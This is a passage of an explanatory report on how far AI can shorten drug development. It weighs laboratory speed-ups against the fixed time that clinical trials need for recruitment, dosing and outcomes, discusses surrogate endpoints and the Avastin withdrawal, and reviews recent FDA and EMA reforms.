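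The same AI can therefore shorten a laboratory project far more than a drug programme. Hebenstreit and colleagues imagine a three-year laboratory project in which future AI does the thinking 100 times as fast and the physical work 25 times as fast. Only three months of the project are spent waiting for biological processes such as cell growth, so the total falls tenfold, to 3.6 months. Speeding up only the laboratory part of the 12-year drug programme would make the whole programme at most 1.7 times as fast. Even the laboratory figures may be too high, since seven of the eight senior researchers they surveyed thought a 25-fold speed-up of experiments was an overestimate.

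### Time saved before human trials

Insilico Medicine reports an average of 13 months from starting a project to choosing a candidate drug, compared with an industry norm of 2.5 to 4 years. That would save 17 to 35 months. In a later update, the company reports a range of 12 to 18 months and 31 candidates so far.

Insilico compared its projects with a general range, for which it gives no source, rather than with conventional projects on similar targets. An average time to a candidate also leaves out projects that never produced one, and each company decides when a molecule is good enough to count as a candidate.

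The estimated speed-up depends heavily on the norm used for comparison. Rentosertib took 18 months to become a candidate. Hebenstreit and colleagues compare this with a norm of at least five to six years and get a speed-up of more than threefold. With Insilico's norm, the speed-up would be 1.7 to 2.7-fold. Hebenstreit and colleagues also cite industry estimates that AI cuts the time and cost of research up to the preclinical stage by 25 to 50%. Applied to the five years in the example, that would save 15 to 30 months, which is close to Insilico's claim. A saving of one to three years is plausible, although nobody has measured it in a controlled comparison.

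Rentosertib entered human testing 30 months after the project began, so the remaining animal tests and paperwork took about a year. *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing* (2025) cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that streamlining this stage could cut the usual time to a first human trial from about 24 months to 12–15 months.

### Where the clinical years go

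A trial has to recruit patients, treat them, wait for outcomes and analyse the data. Recruitment often takes longer than treatment. Insilico needed nine months to enrol 71 patients for rentosertib's Phase 2a trial, though treatment lasted only 12 weeks. The trial took about 14 months, and could have finished in about five if every patient had joined on the first day.

| Part of clinical development | Example of its length | What mainly determines it | Has AI shortened it? |
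|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | 16.3 months in 2025 | Eligible patients and hospital staff | Perhaps in some trials, but not across the industry |
| Dosing | 12 weeks for rentosertib's early trial | The disease and the treatment | No evidence |
| Waiting for outcomes | 16 weeks for psoriasis, two years or more for melanoma | The disease | Not directly |
| Analysis and gaps between trials | Often months | Companies and regulators | The FDA is testing this |
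| Final review | About 16 months | The regulator | No measured saving yet |

The recruitment figure comes from Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026), written by an executive at IQVIA. The figure a year earlier was 14.9 months. Clinical development as a whole took 9.7 years in 2023, 8.9 in 2024 and 10 in 2025, so it slowed again as companies used more AI. Roland says the evidence of AI's impact concerns success rates at small companies, not overall speed. AI may still have saved time in individual trials. The IQVIA Institute found that cancer trials recruited faster in 2025 but also made up a larger share of the trials that finished recruiting, which cancelled out the gain in the overall figures.

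AI can search medical records for people who meet a trial's entry requirements. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (2026) covers a test of such matching at several centres and its use in practice. Finding patients faster could shorten trials. Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points*, studied the trials behind 188 US approvals of cancer drugs. They estimated that a typical survival trial takes 46 months if it enrols 18 patients a month, and that trials are 0.4 months shorter for each additional patient enrolled per month. Doubling recruitment would therefore save about seven months. But software can't increase the number of eligible patients, and those it finds must still live near enough and agree to take part.

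Suppose three of the seven clinical years in the earlier example are spent dosing patients and waiting for outcomes. If AI made everything else ten times as fast, including the laboratory work, the programme would take 3.9 years instead of 12. Three of those years would still be dosing and waiting, and how long that takes depends on the disease.

### Earlier substitutes for survival

Researchers running a survival trial have to wait until enough participants have died to compare the treatments. If a drug lowers the death rate by a quarter, they need about 380 deaths to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. In advanced cancer those deaths may occur within a year or two, but after successful surgery for an early tumour they can take a decade. A more effective drug delays deaths further, but researchers then need fewer deaths to show that it works.

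Researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, which they can measure sooner than survival and hope will predict it. One is the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink by a set amount. Another is progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies. Of the approvals from 2006 to 2017 that Chen and colleagues studied, 38% relied on response rate, 34% on progression-free survival, and 28% on overall survival or, in a few cases, patients' own reports of how they felt.

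After adjusting for recruitment speed and how much treatment patients had already received, the researchers found that using progression-free survival instead of overall survival as the trial endpoint saved 11 months (95% interval 5 to 17), and using response rate saved 19 months (13 to 25). These savings are useful, but too small to cut a ten-year process to two years.

The approval of Avastin (bevacizumab) for breast cancer shows the risk. In one trial, adding Avastin to chemotherapy lengthened median progression-free survival by 5.5 months. The FDA approved this use in February 2008 on the condition that later trials confirmed the benefit, even though its advisers had voted 5 to 4 against. *Regulatory Decision to Withdraw Avastin (bevacizumab) First-line Metastatic Breast Cancer Indication* (Pazdur, 2010) reports that the gain shrank to between 0.9 and 2.9 months in the follow-up trials.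 None of four breast cancer trials showed that women on Avastin lived longer, and the drug caused serious harms, including bleeding and heart failure. Investigators attributed the deaths of about 1% of patients to it.

Pazdur, who ran the FDA's cancer drug office, suggested that part of the original gain was luck. Researchers had stopped the first trial early, after 65% of the planned events, when an estimate is more likely to be unusually high. The FDA revoked Avastin's approval for this use on 18 November 2011, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Commissioner Announces Decision on Bevacizumab*, almost four years after granting it.

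AI might find better substitutes for measuring survival, perhaps by combining scans and blood tests. To check a substitute, researchers need trials that recorded both it and survival. Old trials can supply this data for familiar treatments, but a substitute that predicts survival with chemotherapy may not do so with a drug that acts in a new way.

### Larger effects and smaller trials

Optimists expect AI to produce drugs that work much better, which would make trials shorter. Amodei argues in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* that larger effects allow smaller, less expensive trials and can qualify a drug for faster approval.

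The statistics support him. To compare the share of patients alive after one year in two equal groups, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the one-year survival rates, and 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. Suppose half of patients survive a year on the standard treatment and the trial enrols 18 people a month:

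| One-year survival on the new drug | Patients needed in total | Recruitment | Recruitment plus one year of follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 770 | 43 months | 55 months |
| 70% | 182 | 10 months | 22 months |
| 80% | 72 | 4 months | 16 months |

Tripling the benefit cuts the number of patients by more than 90%, but the trial still needs a year of follow-up. Small trials can also miss uncommon harms, as with rentosertib, and only 36 people would take the new drug in the smallest trial here. A company may therefore prove a benefit quickly but still need hundreds more patients to show that the drug is safe.

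Past trials support this argument less than the formula does. Chen and colleagues expected trials of more active drugs to be shorter, but found no significant link between trial length and response rate. Companies usually fix a trial's size before they know how well the drug works, and few cancer drugs have had effects as large as those in the lower rows of the table. Among the survival trials in their data, the median size was 676 patients, close to the number in the top row. Large effects could shorten trials a great deal, but AI would first have to produce drugs that have them.

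### Running many trials at once

A company or a country can also test many drugs in parallel, in the time it takes to test one. If ten candidates each have the usual one-in-eight chance of approval and their results are independent, there is a 74% chance that at least one succeeds. Parallel trials could therefore bring a treatment for some disease sooner even if no individual trial became shorter. The gain is smaller if all ten drugs act on the same target, because a mistaken idea about the disease would make them all fail.

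The trials would also compete for patients. If ten trials draw on a pool of patients that could fill only one at normal speed, each recruits a tenth as fast. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing several drugs with one shared control group. Testing ten drugs this way takes 11 groups of patients, instead of the 20 needed for ten separate trials.

Amodei suggests going further with "synthetic control arms", which replace some or all of the untreated patients with data from past patients or a model. This could nearly halve the number of people a two-group trial must recruit, but it gives up some of the protection of random assignment. If past patients were sicker or received worse care, an ineffective drug would look effective.

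### The covid-19 vaccines

The covid-19 vaccines show that development can go much faster. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine for emergency use eleven months later, on 11 December. Researchers had a head start because earlier work on related coronaviruses had pointed to the spike protein as a target and mRNA technology already existed. Companies overlapped trial phases, governments paid for manufacturing before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators reviewed data as they arrived.

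Pfizer's main trial also reached its final count of covid-19 cases quickly. It enrolled about 43,000 volunteers and recorded 170 cases in less than four months, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The trial was fast because the virus was spreading widely, people fell ill within days of infection, and the vaccine worked extremely well. If infections had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed roughly ten times as long to reach 170 cases.

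A cancer programme could copy the overlapping trial phases and early manufacturing if someone paid to prepare for drugs that mostly fail. Its trials would still take longer to produce results, because tumours return over months or years. The FDA also accepted a typical safety follow-up of about two months for emergency use in a pandemic, which would be too short for a drug that patients take for years.

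### What regulators have changed

Regulators have begun to remove some avoidable delays. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal tests for antibodies and some other drugs, partly by using computer models and human cells. This could shorten the work before human trials if the replacements predict harm in people at least as well as animal tests do.

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). The agencies ask developers to define what an AI system is for, document its data, test it in proportion to the risk, and keep checking it once it is in use. They hope that AI will reduce development time and animal testing, but the principles do not remove any trial or lower the standard of evidence for approval.

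A bigger change followed in February, when Prasad and Makary (2026) announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* that the agency would normally require one well-controlled trial plus supporting evidence, instead of two trials. The supporting evidence can come from sources such as animal research or drugs of the same class. Makary was the FDA's commissioner. Prasad led its centre for vaccines and other biological medicines, and had also worked on the study of substitute endpoints by Chen and colleagues. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former senior FDA officials raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy.

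Requiring one large trial instead of two may save only a little time, because companies often run the two side by side. Dropping one reduces the cost and the number of patients needed more than it shortens development. The FDA has been legally able to accept a single trial since 1997, and it has often approved cancer drugs that way. One experienced cancer drug developer told BioSpace, in *FDA’s One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution*, that she had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s.

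The FDA also published draft guidance in February on treatments tailored to individual patients with rare diseases (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Advances a Plausible Mechanism Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development*, 2026). The guidance matters most where there are too few patients for an ordinary trial, so it offers little help with common cancers.

Another reform aims to cut the months of administrative delay between trial phases, according to BMJ Group's *US pushes real time clinical trials to eliminate “dead time” in approvals*. In April 2026 the FDA announced that AstraZeneca and Amgen had started the first "real-time" trials, in which its reviewers see agreed signals of safety and benefit while a trial is still running. Bloomberg Law's *FDA Plans to Speed Up Drug Trials With Real-Time Data, AI* (2026) reports that the agency's AI chief said the plan could save "months, if not years",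 but this was a forecast made with only two trials under way.

The FDA has not yet settled how to measure such savings. Its request for public comments, *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), asked how to judge whether AI speeds up recruitment or the move from Phase 1 to Phase 2, and what to compare AI-assisted trials with. *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that companies and academics replied that the FDA should first clarify the pilot's aims and set specific measures of success.

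In his June essay, Amodei warns that AI could produce so many drug candidates that, without reform, it would "simply jam or overload this system". He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity, dosage and other results that currently require experiments, so that companies can skip those experiments once the predictions prove reliable. Setting the standards early makes sense because it takes few resources and doesn't commit anyone to accepting a method that fails.

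Amodei also asks regulators to be less sceptical of treatments that appear to work very well "out of the blue". He says the present system assumes that drug candidates often don't work and often have serious safety problems. His request is harder to justify today, because about nine in ten candidates that enter human trials fail, and AI-enabled drugs have so far done no better than others in Phase 2. A regulator could reasonably relax its requirements for a particular kind of prediction after comparing it with the results of completed trials, provided developers recorded the predictions before those results were known.
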